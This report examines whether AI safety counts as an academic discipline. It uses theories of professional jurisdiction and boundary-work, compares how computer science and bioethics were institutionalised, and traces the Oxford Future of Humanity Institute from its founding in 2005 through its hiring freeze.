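# AI safety as an academic discipline: university centres, departments and disciplinary status

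## What makes a field of research an academic discipline

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call it an academic discipline in their opening sentence, but qualify this a few paragraphs later in a footnote. They say they mean any recognisably cohesive community of researchers with a shared subject, and that readers who reserve "discipline" for communities with more institutional standing, such as departments of their own, can read "field" instead.

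Using "field" and "discipline" interchangeably doesn't affect their argument, which is about which research the label should cover. The difference matters more to a student who wants a doctorate in the subject, or to a dean deciding whether to give it a professorship. In this report, a field is a recognisable community of researchers who work on a shared subject, whatever its place in universities. A discipline is a field that universities recognise by hiring, teaching and awarding degrees in its name.

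Much of the technical work in AI safety concerns systems like the language models behind chatbots. Developers train these models on examples and feedback instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell what a model will do in a new situation just by reading the code. Some researchers test whether a model will give instructions for making a dangerous chemical, or attack it as a malicious user would (red-teaming). Others study the computations inside the model (interpretability), because they think good behaviour in tests may not be enough to rely on. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend. One of its problems is how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one proposed solution, called debate, the system defends its output against a second AI system, and a human judges whether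 the defence succeeded.

The field also includes plenty of work without experiments, such as proposals for governing AI, or philosophical arguments about whether very capable systems would come to pursue goals at odds with human interests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with helping to set the early technical agenda. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) still described a "nascent" community with no independent conference, whose members met at workshops attached to the big AI conferences. The scope of the term "AI safety" is disputed, especially whether it includes AI ethics, meaning research on fairness, accountability, privacy and the social effects of AI.

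### Departments and research centres

A department is a permanent university unit that appoints professors and awards degrees. When a professor of chemistry retires, the chemistry department asks for permission to fill the post, and its members read the applications and choose another chemist. The university pays the salary from its permanent budget. The department's members also decide what chemistry students have to learn and whether a doctoral thesis is good enough.

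A research centre grows up around a topic. Typically a professor who already has a post in some department wins a grant or a gift and uses it to hire researchers, on contracts that last about as long as the money does. Universities call this soft money: grants and gifts that run out. When it does run out the contracts end, and the centre shrinks or closes unless somebody finds more, without anyone having had to decide that the topic was unimportant. A centre usually cannot appoint a professor either. It has to persuade a department to take the person, and the department will judge the candidate by its own standards. Doctoral students who spend every working day at a centre still get their degrees from the department that admitted them. (There are exceptions both ways. A big enough endowment makes a centre nearly permanent, and plenty of professors in American medical schools live on grants.)

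Centres can still be good places to do research. *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* credits them with getting people from different disciplines to talk to each other, which departments do not always do well. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2013) recounts the social psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 complaint about "the ethnocentrism of disciplines", in which departments look inward and give little or no attention to important topics that lie between them. A centre can fill such a gap as soon as it has funding, but it has much more difficulty offering researchers a career.

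### Jurisdiction

The central idea of the sociologist Andrew Abbott's book *The System of Professions* (1988) also applies to academic disciplines, although the book deals more with doctors, lawyers and librarians than with professors. The idea is jurisdiction, a group's accepted claim to be the one that defines and handles a kind of problem. Professions compete for jurisdictions. According to a later review, also titled *The system of professions*, Abbott thinks an occupation is a profession because its members' knowledge is abstract enough to apply to new problems, which lets them claim work that nobody did before.

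*Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006), for example, uses Abbott's scheme to explain how American lawyers and accountants came to share tax work. Federal tax laws in the early twentieth century created a large amount of new work that no profession had claimed. Accountants argued that their part of it consisted of applying skills they already had from preparing and auditing financial statements. Lawyers could have claimed all of it, since a tax can easily be described as a dispute between the state and a property owner, and the public then preferred lawyers as tax advisers. But most lawyers knew little about tax and had more than enough other work. They kept the parts that required judgement and a knowledge of precedent, and sent the rest to the accountants.

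According to Abbott, groups press such claims in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. Nnona observes that newcomers tend to begin in the workplace because they can start doing the job there without provoking anyone. They then try to persuade the public to see the problem their way. Law can close a jurisdiction to outsiders altogether. In 2000, for instance, the American Bar Association's House of Delegates rejected a proposal to let lawyers share fees with non-lawyers, which would have made joint firms with accountants possible.

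A profession that wins a dispute in one arena, such as formal negotiation, may not win it in another, such as the workplace. *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (Abbott, 1986) mentions the formal treaties that American lawyers negotiated with rival occupations, including one with the accountants in 1944. The lawyers regarded these treaties as great achievements, but Abbott found that they had little to do with what went on in the workplace.

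When two groups dispute who should do some kind of work, one may take it over entirely, they may divide it, as with tax, or one may end up working under the other. Florence Nightingale wanted nursing to be a freestanding profession that ran the hospital, but it ended up under the supervision of doctors. A research specialty whose members all hold posts in another discipline's departments is in a loosely similar position. Its members may know more about their problem than anyone else does, but other people decide who gets hired.

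A field that grows up around a technology can have rivals other than professions. Abbott's 1986 article examines decades of complaints about unqualified people doing legal work and finds that American lawyers competed chiefly with corporations, and British lawyers with the state. Nnona, drawing on Abbott, argues that a group's claim to jurisdiction is weaker when it rests on an object than when it rests on an activity, because the group often loses jurisdiction when the object changes or disappears. A field that bases its claim on understanding a particular machine is therefore in a riskier position than one that bases it on preventing a particular kind of harm.

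One reviewer of *The System of Professions* thinks its theory can predict where the next dispute over jurisdiction will arise, but has too many variables to predict who will win.

### Why disciplines last

Menand (2010), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, dates academic disciplines to the rise of the modern research university between 1870 and 1915. Work in Progress' account of Jacobs's book, *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs* (2014), dates their dominance in the present form to after the Second World War. Despite this recent origin, American universities have much the same departments as one another, and reformers who want to replace them with something more flexible have had little success.

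*Chaos of Disciplines* (Abbott, 2000) explains academic disciplines by two institutions that sustain each other, the department and the national job market for people with doctorates. History departments hire people with doctorates in history. Almost every university has a history department, so graduates can apply to hundreds of employers, which makes the degree worth taking. If one university replaced its history department with something more up to date, its doctoral students would graduate with a credential that no department elsewhere hires for. Hardly any university leaves the system for this reason.

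Brint and colleagues (2012), drawing on Abbott, point out in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* that the same structure also organises undergraduate majors, which strengthens it. They add that departments built around disciplines were an American invention that spread only slowly to Europe and Asia, so the argument fits the United States best. An essay in Harvard Magazine is harsher, arguing that disciplines try to monopolise both the knowledge in their fields and "the production of the producers". It gives the example of law, where only lawyers train lawyers because students can study nothing but legal history outside a law school.

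Fields that form around a problem lack these supports. Abbott argues that such fields cannot replace disciplines because there are too many of them and they don't last long enough. If a university had opened a department of acid rain in 1985, it would have had to explain why acid rain deserved a department and other urgent problems didn't. Once regulation had brought the worst of the problem down, the university would have been left with tenured professors of acid rain and graduates with degrees in a subject few people still studied. A centre would have suited the work better and been easier to close.

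Hiring records show that academic job markets are only partly closed to people trained in other fields. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore linked the doctorates of 107,039 American tenure-track professors to the departments that employed them between 2011 and 2023. They sorted the departments into 116 fields and found that 37% of the professors worked in a field other than that of their doctorate. The share was 22% in economics, which has a reputation for being closed, 28% in computer science and 96% in international affairs.

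This is a real problem for the theory, but a smaller one than it appears from the 37% figure. Part of that figure comes from dividing universities into 116 fields. With ten broad domains instead, the share falls to 17%. Most moves are between neighbouring fields, such as physics and astronomy. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore also compared each professor's publications before and after the first tenure-track job, and found that 77.5% of those who had changed field had kept to the same topic. The largest group had been publishing on the hiring field's topics all along, but had earned their doctorates under another field's name.

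Changing field also seems to put academics at a disadvantage. People who changed field took 7.1 years on average to get from doctorate to tenure-track post, against 5.4 for those who stayed. Some of that gap may exist only because people looked for a post in their own field first and gave up. But the data exclude people who tried to change field and never got a post, so the true disadvantage could well be larger.

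This evidence weakens Abbott's argument but leaves it usable. Departments do keep control of the jobs, but they care much less than the theory implies about the field of a candidate's doctorate, provided the candidate's research already resembles their own. So a subject can have its own posts and departments for a long time while other disciplines train the people who fill them. For every 100 professors in gender studies, for example, the field takes in 56 more from other fields than it sends out.

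### Boundary-work and intellectual movements

Abbott's two books explain what a group gains by having a jurisdiction and how disciplines keep theirs. They explain less about how a new group becomes accepted, which happens partly through argument about what the subject is.

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) called this kind of argument boundary-work. Scientists do it when they pick out certain characteristics of science to set it apart from a rival activity. Philosophers had long failed to agree on what separates science from everything else, but Gieryn noticed that people draw the line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and research funders pay physicists but not psychics. Boundary-work can help scientists gain authority and careers, deny both to people they regard as impostors, and resist political interference.

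Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the late nineteenth century, when there was very little money or employment for British scientists. Tyndall had two rivals. One was the Church, which had authority over how people understood nature and a good deal of power over education. Bishops called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and Tyndall backed a proposal to test whether prayer worked by having the country pray for the patients of one hospital and comparing death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused an enormous row. The other rival was engineering. Self-taught mechanics had given Britain its steam engines, and many people concluded that industry had no need of scientists. Tyndall gave a fair description of science in both disputes, but he stressed that it was experimental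 and useful when arguing against the clergy, and stressed the theory behind useful things when arguing against the engineers.

As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, a field's boundaries affect what researchers have to read, who works with whom, and which people the public and politicians treat as experts. These effects grow as journals, funding bodies and departments build the boundaries into their own rules.

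Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, look at the earlier stage, when a loose group with a programme is trying to change what other academics do. They treat such groups as similar to social movements and offer four propositions about when they succeed. A movement is more likely to start when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field. It does better if it can get money, jobs and other key resources, and if it has places where members can spend sustained time with possible recruits. It also has to relate its ideas to concerns that people in existing fields already have.

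In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Frickel says it is largely mistaken to think that the best new ideas drive science. On this view, ideas succeed when their champions organise support for them. His examples of new fields arriving in a cluster include the degree programmes in women's studies and African American studies that American universities began to create in the 1970s, after a decade of political protest. The quality of the ideas alone would not easily explain that timing.

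The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Frickel described the theory to him as something like a recipe, still under development. A movement may therefore fit the four propositions partly because some of its members have read them. The evidence for the propositions is also fairly thin, since they come from a selection of historical cases, and Frickel said in the same interview that case studies alone cannot support general conclusions.

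### Five marks of a discipline

There is no agreed test for whether a field is a discipline. The working paper *What Are Academic Disciplines?* (2009) covers anthropological, sociological, historical, managerial and other answers, which pick out different things. But the theories above point to particular things that a discipline has and a mere field may lack, and each leaves evidence that an outsider can look up.

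1. Permanent posts of its own. These are what keep Abbott's job market going. The evidence is in job advertisements and budgets: does the advertisement name the field, and who pays the salary once the first grant has ended? A professor of philosophy who happens to work on the subject holds a post in philosophy, and the next holder may work on Plato.
2. Degrees of its own, because a field without them depends on others to produce its researchers. What counts is the name on the certificate and the unit that examines the candidate. A doctorate counts for more than a master's degree here, since it is the doctorate that qualifies people to train the next generation.
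3. Departments of its own. Plenty of units have "department", "institute" or "school" on the door, so the name settles little. The test is whether the unit can appoint a professor and admit a doctoral student without another department's consent.
4. Journals and societies of its own. Editors and reviewers do boundary-work every time they reject a paper as off the subject. It is easy to found a journal, though, so the thing to find out is whether researchers send it their best work and whether hiring committees give them credit for that.
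5. Recognition by outsiders as the authority on its problems, which is jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. Here one looks at whom governments, courts, funders and companies turn to when the problem comes up, and whether they could just as well have called somebody else. An official list of disciplines is evidence too, but of a state's decision, and the treaties of the American lawyers are a warning against assuming that the workplace will follow.

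A field can acquire the marks of a discipline in no fixed order, and can have some of them for decades without the rest. International affairs has departments, for example, but very few of their professors hold a doctorate in international affairs. Some marks also count for more than others. A few willing researchers can start a journal or a society with a little money, but a permanent post requires a university to commit a salary for about thirty years, usually by turning down another subject that wanted the post. So it helps to ask, for each mark, who paid for it, who did the hiring and who had the power to decide.

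## Computer science and bioethics: two earlier fields and where universities put them

Computer science and bioethics both took shape in American universities between the 1950s and the 1970s, and people in both argued about whether their field was a discipline. Universities gave computer science its own departments. Bioethics, the study of the ethical problems that medicine and biology raise, ended up mostly in research centres and medical schools, and most people who work on it trained in another field, such as philosophy, law or medicine.

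### How computer science left the mathematics department

American universities had computers before anyone there had a job studying them. In *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science*, Knuth says he thinks programming courses began largely because IBM gave universities about 100 computers during the 1950s, on condition that they taught programming. Engineers at universities such as MIT and Illinois had a head start because they were building their own computers. But few people thought of programming as an academic subject. Knuth himself, then a graduate student in mathematics, had written two compilers (programs that translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine) and still regarded programming as a hobby.

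George Forsythe came to Stanford as a professor of mathematics in 1957 and did not at first want a separate computer science department. In 1959 he thought undergraduates needed only one new course, an introduction to programming, and that mathematicians should work computing into their existing courses. Hiring became a problem because he and a colleague, John Herriot, wanted to recruit people who worked on programming and artificial intelligence, which didn't count as mathematics. Stanford's administration supported them and in 1961 let them set up a Division of Computer Science inside the mathematics department. The division became a separate department on January 1, 1965, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *George Elmer Forsythe*.

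Forsythe did much of this by post. Knuth counted 195 letters that Forsythe wrote in January and February 1964, of which 48 were attempts to recruit faculty. In a memo from the same weeks, Forsythe told the dean that Wisconsin was making a major effort in computer science. Meanwhile, other universities were citing Stanford as an example.

Purdue University opened the first American department of computer sciences in October 1962, according to Rice and Rosen's *History of the Department*. It was first partly because of its name, since Carnegie, Pennsylvania and Michigan had graduate programmes in much the same subject under titles like "Communication Science". *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) mentions that Cambridge in England had offered a diploma since 1953, which its promoters called the world's first. Purdue's department initially belonged to a division with mathematics and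 statistics, whose head also ran the mathematics department. All three shared one graduate committee and one system of PhD qualifying exams. Rice and Rosen describe the computer sciences department as fully independent only by the start of the 1970s.

Mathematicians seem to have been more uninterested than hostile. Forsythe complained in 1970 that they showed very little sign of caring about questions such as how fast a procedure can run or how to prove a program correct. Electrical engineers had a stronger claim to the field because they built the machines, and some computer science departments grew out of engineering instead of mathematics. Ceruzzi (1989), in *Electronics, Technology and Computer Science, 1940-1975*, calls the history of electrical engineering and computer science a coevolution.

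### Departments first, arguments afterwards

The society and the journal came first. Forsythe was editing the journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 1955, seven years before Purdue had a department. Posts, departments and graduate degrees then followed at about the same time. Purdue started its master's and doctoral programmes in the year it founded the department, and its *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996* records the first three master's degrees in 1964 and the first two doctorates in 1966. These students' teachers had necessarily taken their own degrees in other subjects.

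Purdue's undergraduate degree came last, in 1967 or 1968. At about the same time, an ACM committee recommended a model bachelor's degree, Curriculum 68, to universities. Samuel Conte, the head of Purdue's department, sat on the committee, and the model closely resembled what Purdue was teaching. A shared curriculum helps create the job market that Abbott describes, because a department can hire someone from a distant university and have a fair idea of what they know.

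Most of this had already happened by September 1967, when *Science* published the best-known defence of the subject, *Computer Science* (Newell, Perlis and Simon, 1967). Newell, Perlis and Simon reported that people often asked professors of computer science whether there was such a thing. They answered that any phenomena can have a science, and that since there are computers, computer science is the study of them, just as botany is the study of plants.

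Newell and colleagues then answered six objections. One was that computers are artificial and therefore obey no fixed laws. They replied that this argument would also rule out much of organic chemistry and the biology of hybrid corn. Another was that a computer is only an instrument, like a thermometer, so studying it should lead back to the sciences that use it. They replied that the computer was so new and complex that no existing science covered its behaviour. They accepted that studying computers may require electronics, mathematics or psychology, but denied that computer science was a branch of any of them.

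This is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, done by people who already held posts in the discipline they were defending. Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science Research Review* (1966) lists Alan Perlis as head of its computer science department and Herbert Simon as a professor of computer sciences. They based their claim on a machine, which is riskier on Nnona's argument, but they reduced the risk by defining "computers" to include the hardware, the programs, the algorithms and everything that goes with them. To support this definition, they cited the wisdom of the ACM's founders in putting "computing machinery" in its name. Two years earlier, the ACM's members had voted by 3,794 to 2,203 to drop those words, which stayed only because a change needed a two-thirds majority.

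Forsythe was less confident than the three professors. In the 1970 memorandum that contains his complaint about mathematicians, he considered that the hard applications of computing might move into other disciplines and that mathematicians might absorb the core. Even then, he thought, universities would have been right to create the departments in the 1960s. He deplored the departmental system, but given that universities were organised that way, he saw no other way to get the research going.

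Other scientists were slow to accept computer science. Rice and Rosen recall that throughout the 1970s many of them knew computing only through the programming language Fortran and assumed there was nothing more to it. Purdue's department regularly ranked in the national top ten but still had to keep justifying its existence to the rest of the university. Even within the field, Gerald Sussman of MIT denies that computer science is a science, in a statement reprinted in the National Research Council's *Computer Science* (2004). According to *Credimus* (2017), members of computer science departments still often discuss whether theirs is a coherent discipline, since the theorists feel closest to mathematics and the people who build systems feel closest to engineering. The paper's own answer is that it is at least decently coherent. By 2017 Purdue's department was 55 years old, so universities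 evidently don't wait for agreement about what a subject is before giving it a department.

### Military money, employers and students

Federal funding for computer science research in the United States rose from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Much of this money came from the military. The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, set up a computing office in 1962, and within two years it was giving the field more money than all other federal agencies combined, according to the National Academies. At Carnegie, the agency paid for the whole department's work, with some help from the Mellon family.

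Stanford's division and Purdue's department both existed before DARPA provided much money, so that money can't have led to their founding, although the Army and Navy had supported computing research earlier. DARPA's money did help the field's later development a great deal. Federal agencies paid for most of the research equipment in university computer science departments, which few universities could have afforded alone. At Purdue, however, the university's administration decided how many teaching positions the department had. Federal research money would have funded centres just as well as departments.

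Hardware costs may also have influenced what computer scientists studied. *Infrastructure to Abstraction*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, argues that in the 1960s and 1970s machines were expensive and IBM increasingly controlled them, so universities moved towards more theoretical work, which needed less equipment and more people with degrees. Historians have often attributed this shift to a wish for prestige.

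As early as 1959, Forsythe noticed that companies with computers were hiring most mathematics majors as soon as they graduated. Through the 1970s, almost every computer science department had posts it couldn't fill because industry was competing for the same PhDs. A 2013 review of Ensmenger's history of programming in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out that new technologies often produce no discipline. In this case, academics wanted an intellectual foundation for programming while employers wanted educational standards, and a computer science degree could satisfy both.

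The surge in undergraduate enrolment came too late to explain why the first computer science departments were founded. Purdue took in 80 to 100 new computer science majors a year in the early 1970s, 300 in 1979 and more than 500 in 1981. One senior course had about 150 students and one half-time assistant to mark their work. The administration offered the department more positions, which Rice and Rosen call a completely safe offer for the administration because the department couldn't fill the ones it had. These years were miserable for the staff, but enrolment on this scale made the department very hard to close.

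### Bioethics and the Hastings Center

Bioethics began in centres. Daniel Callahan, who had a doctorate in philosophy, and Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center, a think tank, in 1969. Georgetown University opened the Kennedy Institute in 1970 (Chadwick and Wilson 2018, *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*) or 1971 (Montgomery 2016, *Bioethics as a Governance Practice*). Doctors had long treated medical ethics as their own business. By the late 1960s that was harder to defend, because the public had learned of unethical experiments on vulnerable people and new treatments raised questions that medical training didn't answer, such as which patients should get a kidney machine when there weren't enough.

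Callahan's 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline", which later appeared in Portuguese as *A Bioética como Disciplina* (2017), considers what kind of subject bioethics should be. Callahan had spent months persuading a group of doctors that a good medical education didn't qualify them to make good ethical decisions. After they accepted this, they brought Callahan a terrible case and asked for a yes or a no. Callahan mumbled something about not being qualified, and the doctors asked who was.

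The essay argues that bioethics was not yet a full discipline, and that this was fortunate. Most people in it had come from other fields and were working out their methods as they went. The established disciplines Callahan had seen at work were arrogant, isolated and narrow, and a subject without settled standards could still avoid that. Callahan wanted bioethicists to serve the doctors and biologists who had to make decisions, even if this made the scholarship less elegant, and proposed that an important test of the discipline would be how much doctors and scientists called on it. That test is very close to the fifth mark, recognition by outsiders. The essay contains little about departments.

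Callahan also listed what a bioethicist would have to learn, including sociology, psychology, history, some science and the methods of philosophical ethics, and admitted that the list was impossible. Schütz, in *Strategic Ambiguity*, observes that it described the Hastings Center's working groups much better than it described any one person. A centre can cover most of the list by bringing together a philosopher, a lawyer and a doctor, none of whom needs a new degree. In practice, Schütz writes, bioethics became an "oligopoly of fields" made up of philosophy, clinical medicine and law, which soon pushed out theology and history. Its questions also narrowed. Callahan later regretted that discussion of biology's effects on society had given way to matters like improving consent forms, and thought this inevitable because the broad questions were harder to fund.

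### Regulation as a source of academic jobs

Outsiders recognised bioethics early. The Library of Congress made it a subject heading in 1974, citing Callahan's essay. Senator Edward Kennedy argued that federal policy on medicine shouldn't come from doctors alone, and helped persuade President Nixon to establish a national commission on research with human subjects. In 1978 the commission produced the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for researchers to follow: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Beauchamp and Childress developed a similar approach in a 1979 textbook. According to Montgomery, the sociologist John Evans thinks bioethics' claim to be a discipline rests on this method of reasoning from a few principles.

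The law that created the commission allowed no more than five of its 11 members to be scientists or doctors. Most of the others were to come from law, philosophy, theology, the social sciences and the general public. This transferred jurisdiction away from medicine, but members could qualify as lawyers or philosophers without a degree in bioethics.

Ethics committees, which review proposed experiments or advise hospitals on difficult cases, created a steadier supply of work, but that work didn't always lead to academic posts. In Britain, Montgomery argues, bioethics moved into committees and regulators faster than into universities, and few people see themselves as professional bioethicists. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has called bioethics "a meeting ground" for several disciplines and denied that it is a discipline itself. Doctors kept more of their authority in British courts than in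 public life. From 1957 judges decided negligence cases by asking whether the doctor had followed normal medical practice. The Supreme Court changed this for informed consent only in 2015, long after newspapers had begun calling philosophers ethics experts.

Teaching requirements seem to create more academic jobs than committee seats do, but they don't guarantee a department. *A Brief History of Bioethics in Japan* reports that medical schools throughout the country had added medical ethics to the curriculum by 2000. At first they gave the classes to existing lecturers in fields such as forensic medicine or public health. Then Kyoto University's medical school opened a graduate department of biomedical ethics in 2000 and hired several full-time staff, and the University of Tokyo followed in 2003. In Karachi, by contrast, interviews for *The current status and challenges of bioethics education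 in undergraduate medical education* found no bioethics department at any of the medical colleges studied. Most of the teaching depended on lecturers who took it up on their own initiative, without pay. One private university there had taught the subject for over twenty years, with a proper curriculum and designated staff, but it still borrowed those staff from other departments.

American universities now award degrees in bioethics. HCPLive's *Bioethics Grows but Will Jobs Follow* cites a count of 2,314 degrees and certificates in bioethics and applied ethics from 2000 to 2013. Of these, 1,723 were master's degrees and only 156, about 11 a year, were doctorates. Tia Powell, who directs a master's programme in New York, says in the same article that there aren't enough salaried jobs for the graduates. Many master's students presumably already have another profession and want to add the degree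 to it, so the shortage would matter less to them than to those hoping for a career in bioethics alone.

The field's learned society, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, is open to nearly everybody. When Grossman (2005), in *Bioethics 'Expertise' Comes from All Corners*, asked its president who gets to be a bioethicist, the answer was "Anyone who wants to." The society had 1,600 members then and more than 1,800 by the time Montgomery wrote.

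Careers show the same pattern. The National Academies' *An Examination of Emerging Bioethical Issues in Biomedical Research* (2020) introduces one speaker, Benjamin Wilfond, as the director of a bioethics centre at a children's hospital and a professor in a department of paediatrics. There are exceptions, though the following two are also in medical colleges. Kansas City University has a Department of Bioethics inside its college of osteopathic medicine, according to the programme list of the Association of Bioethics Program Directors. Albany Medical College's *Bioethics Student Outcomes 2018 2026* (2026) reports 63 master's students and 31 professional doctorate students, all enrolled through a centre.

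### The dispute over company money

Bioethicists in medical schools work among the people whose decisions are in question, and often among the companies that fund those people's research. Reviewing two of Callahan's books in The American Scholar, one critic thinks many bioethicists have become mouthpieces for the medical industry, and connects this to where they work. Academic medicine is hierarchical and makes it hard for them to build serious careers. As it grew more dependent on companies, several prominent bioethicists became paid consultants to drug and biotechnology firms.

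The Hastings Center also took company money. Callahan recalls that Pfizer and Eli Lilly each abruptly withdrew an annual grant after the center published articles they disliked, and said that was why. The center survived the loss because it had other income, which someone whose whole salary comes from one company does not have. Critics can still point out that a young researcher who hears this story will think twice about the next article.

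The first argument for working with companies is that it gives bioethicists access to decisions. Callahan's own test was whether the people making the decisions call on bioethicists, and companies make many of the decisions about new drugs. A bioethicist who refuses to deal with them may hear about a badly designed trial only when it is over. Companies are also unlikely to show confidential plans to an outsider without a contract, and a fee is not obviously more corrupting than a salary from a hospital that wants its research approved. This is a decent argument for advising companies, but a much weaker one for letting them pay for scholarship about themselves. Published trials give researchers all the access they need for that work, and the two withdrawn grants show what the money was conditional on.

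### What made the difference

Both fields met with indifference from the older departments, so that can't be the whole explanation. Mid-twentieth-century British and American philosophers mostly avoided practical moral questions. At Harvard in the 1950s, Callahan found a department that treated philosophy as a complicated game with language. Philosophers later changed their minds. Stephen Toulmin wrote in the 1980s that medicine had saved the life of ethics, and Mary Warnock welcomed bioethics as a way out of a dead end. From then on, a philosopher could work on euthanasia and keep a post in philosophy, an option that the people Forsythe wanted to hire did not have in mathematics.

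The demand for graduates differed even more. Thousands of employers wanted programmers, and no older degree fitted the job. Hospitals and regulators wanted some ethical advice, but could get it from a doctor or lawyer with an interest in the subject. Computer science departments therefore had students to teach and places to send them, and each new department could hire PhDs from the others. Bioethics produced 11 doctorates a year, too few to start a job market of that kind.

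Comparing these two fields can't establish which of these conditions mattered most, because the fields differ in almost every respect. Computer science had employers, military money and a growing industry, and the history of bioethics is no guide to what would have happened to computer science without one of them. The comparison does show that a field can get departments without agreeing on what its subject is, as computer science did, and that having a national commission doesn't guarantee many departments, as happened in bioethics. Comparing bioethics in Japan, Britain and Pakistan is in some ways more informative, because the subject is roughly the same in each country while the rules about teaching differ, although the universities and the money differ too.

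The history of bioethics suggests that acceptance by an older discipline can make a new field less likely to get its own department. If computer science departments are willing to hire safety researchers, AI safety may gain many professors without ever needing a department of its own.

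## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford was one of the first university research centres to work on AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study the long-term prospects of humanity. One of its core subjects was existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Oxford placed FHI in the Faculty of Philosophy, its equivalent of a philosophy department. Forsythe's computer scientists at Stanford also started out within another subject but soon had their own department, whereas FHI stayed in the philosophy faculty for 19 years, until Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

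### Three years of money

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy faculty when he heard that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote books about the future, was planning to fund research at Oxford. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. FHI's staff liked to say that he won Martin over when they sat together at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it funded FHI for three years.

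Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, was one of the first people Bostrom hired. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in the early years. Martin's money reached them through a new school that spanned Oxford's faculties. The philosophy faculty still had a say in hiring, and Sandberg had to explain neuroscience to some of its members at his job interview.

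Appointment panels like that one favoured candidates whose work made sense to outside academics. Grants had a similar effect on research. According to Sandberg, staff felt strongly that their papers had to be "academically legible", and they sometimes took on less relevant topics for the funding. FHI's first big project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of improving people's mental abilities. The staff produced what the grant required and used the project as cover to work on questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI published 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.

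According to one complaint that Sandberg reproduces, FHI had too little private money, so it chased academic grants, which came with less relevant work. Private donors might then look at that work and decide FHI wasn't worth supporting. The problem remained in 2013, when the reinsurance company Amlin began funding research on whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could make them all fail at once. Amlin gave £0.9 million over about three years. Sandberg considers the work useful but not a natural fit.

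### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest of the book. It came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about what could go wrong if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves. While he was writing it, FHI also shifted its focus toward AI. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011, with Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind among the speakers, and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. By then it was winding down most of its work on human enhancement.

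Many AI developers doubted that AI safety contained any real science. Partly for that reason, FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences, where computer scientists would judge their work. Some of them later did research that the whole industry uses. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time at FHI before helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of how truthful language models are, and Ough reports that major developers still use it.

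The staff also came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would have to get companies and governments to adopt it. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, which grew into FHI's largest team.

Bostrom's book also solved FHI's funding problem for a while. Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. By the figures in Sandberg's report, it was about three times what FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors combined up to 2016. FHI could now choose its own topics, and just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff.

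Even at that size, the institute had few features of an academic discipline. Its researchers worked on contracts of two or three years. From 2018 it gave scholarships to doctoral students, but they took their degrees in established subjects such as law, engineering, computer science, medicine and zoology. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for somebody whose discipline belonged to another faculty, which was a serious handicap because the institute was hiring computer scientists and biologists.

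Outsiders treated FHI as an authority. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015. Eight people from FHI gave presentations to the British parliament, and in 2021 Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted a book by FHI's Toby Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly. FHI still had no power over its own hiring. Ough writes that by then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

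### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 FHI lost permission to hire or raise funds. The closing statement on its website attributes the freeze to the faculty, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university. Occasional exceptions had to be negotiated. A large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent because FHI could not recruit the people the money was meant to pay for.

Because FHI hired on short contracts, it shrank quickly under this rule. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape what Sandberg calls bureaucratic restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a two-year programme for young researchers, resigned that August. By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017 and could no longer update its website.

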